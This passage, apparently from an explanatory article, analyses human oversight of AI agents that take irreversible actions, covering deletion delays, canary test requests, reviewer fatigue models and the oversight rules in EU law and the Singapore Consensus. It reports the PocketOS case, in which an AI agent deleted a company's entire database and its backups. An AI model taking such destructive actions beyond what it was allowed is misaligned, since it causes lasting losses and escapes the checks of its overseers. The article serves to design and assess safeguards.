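Railway eventually restored PocketOS's data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. This is only one case, but it shows how a delay can limit the damage to an outage instead of a permanent loss.

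Suppose that somebody notices and cancels a share $r$ of the wrongly approved deletions before the delay ends. In the mixed design, the number of permanent losses in 10,000 requests is then

$$2(1-h)(1-r).$$

With a careful reviewer who catches half the mistakes ($h=0.5$) and no delay, that is 1. With a reviewer who catches only 5% and a delay in which people notice 90% of the mistakes the reviewer missed, it is 0.19. For this kind of action, adding a delay could easily help more than any reordering of the checks.

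People will notice a mistaken deletion only if something stops working, so a staged deletion cuts off access to the data first and erases it later. If the volume holds a live database, customers complain within minutes and an engineer restores access. Nobody would have a reason to check if the volume kept working until the end of the 48-hour delay. An archive that people open once a year would need a much longer delay or a separate backup.

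The agent must not have permission to shorten the delay or delete the backup. PocketOS had backups, and the same request destroyed them.

Delays work badly for some irreversible actions, such as making urgent payments or erasing data that a company must delete immediately, and they don't help once an agent has published a secret. In those cases, preventing mistakes depends entirely on the checks before the action.

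#### Planted test requests

Airport security routinely uses planted threats, and Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar practice for agents, in which the deployer inserts known errors called canaries. A reviewer who missed one could be given a break, different duties or more training. A team that owns a production database would use canaries mainly to measure $h$.

Ten planted dangerous requests, spread over several weeks, would give a rough measurement that can distinguish a useful reviewer from a nearly useless one. A reviewer who catches half of the dangerous requests would catch fewer than two of the ten only about 1% of the time, while one who catches 5% would do so about 91% of the time. The planted requests should be ones that the machine passes, since those are where the human reviewer makes a difference, and the gate must ensure that they can't run.

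*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests another test. An organisation would pick some completed tasks and ask reviewers to reconstruct what the agents did, why, and where somebody could have stepped in. This measures whether reviewers understand the work, which a few planted deletions can't do, but not whether they are paying attention when a real request arrives.

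### How many requests to send to a person

Turan's main result concerns escalation. A machine gives each of the 125 actions a risk score, and a person reviews those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold sends more dangerous actions to the person, but also more harmless ones, which tire them. Turan models the reviewer's reliability after $\ell$ reviews as

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr),$$

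where $C$ is the number of requests the person can handle before getting tired. With $C=25$, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points with each further request until only 20% reliability remains, after 65 requests.

| Capacity $C$ | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
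| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, safety is greatest when the person reviews about two thirds of the actions. Past that point, the harm from tiring the person outweighs the benefit of catching more of what the machine would have let through.

Turan says the fatigue curve is assumed and nobody has fitted it to real people. The peak follows from that assumption. The model's reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The actions were also deliberately difficult, and Turan alone classified them, counting two thirds as dangerous. In ordinary work, where nearly all requests are harmless, the best share to send to a person could be much lower than 64%.

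The model is still useful as a warning about the mixed design. If one person answered all 200 irreversible requests in one sitting, they would handle eight times the limit of 25. Spreading the requests across several days or several people would help, as long as reliability recovers with rest, which Turan doesn't model. A team could also reduce the number of requests by adding delays and backups, since actions it can undo no longer have to go to a person.

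### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the current text, providers must enable the people overseeing such a system to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*).

Awareness is a weak remedy for this problem. In Skitka's follow-up to the flight experiment, teaching people about automation bias made them no better at noticing what the aid had failed to flag, which is the task of a person who reviews actions after an automated filter. Article 14 also does not specify whether people should form their own view before they see the machine's output. When a deletion can't be undone, the power to reverse an output is useful only if the person can use it before the deletion runs.

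The Act requires verification by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An organisation that uses AI for this may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. The word "separately" matters because the nurses who had to double-check medicines hardly ever did so independently.

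None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety rules. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A coding agent that maintains an ordinary company's database probably falls into neither group, so Article 14 wouldn't cover it even after those dates.

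The approval tiers in the 2026 Singapore Consensus fit agents more closely, but they describe guidance and industry practice and aren't binding. Under IMDA's framework, organisations should define checkpoints that require human approval, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour or limits set by the user. OpenAI's Operator has a watch mode, a tier between asking for confirmation and refusing outright, in which the user must actively supervise the agent while it works on a sensitive site such as email. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask the user to confirm an action or hand control back so that the user can change the action's details before it runs.

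Handing control back to a person would suit the PocketOS case, because someone who had to choose which volume to delete would have to identify the right one. But neither the EU rules nor the Singapore tiers specify whether a person should decide before or after an automated check. A company could comply with both while using an automated filter whose human reviewer catches one in twenty of the problems the filter misses.
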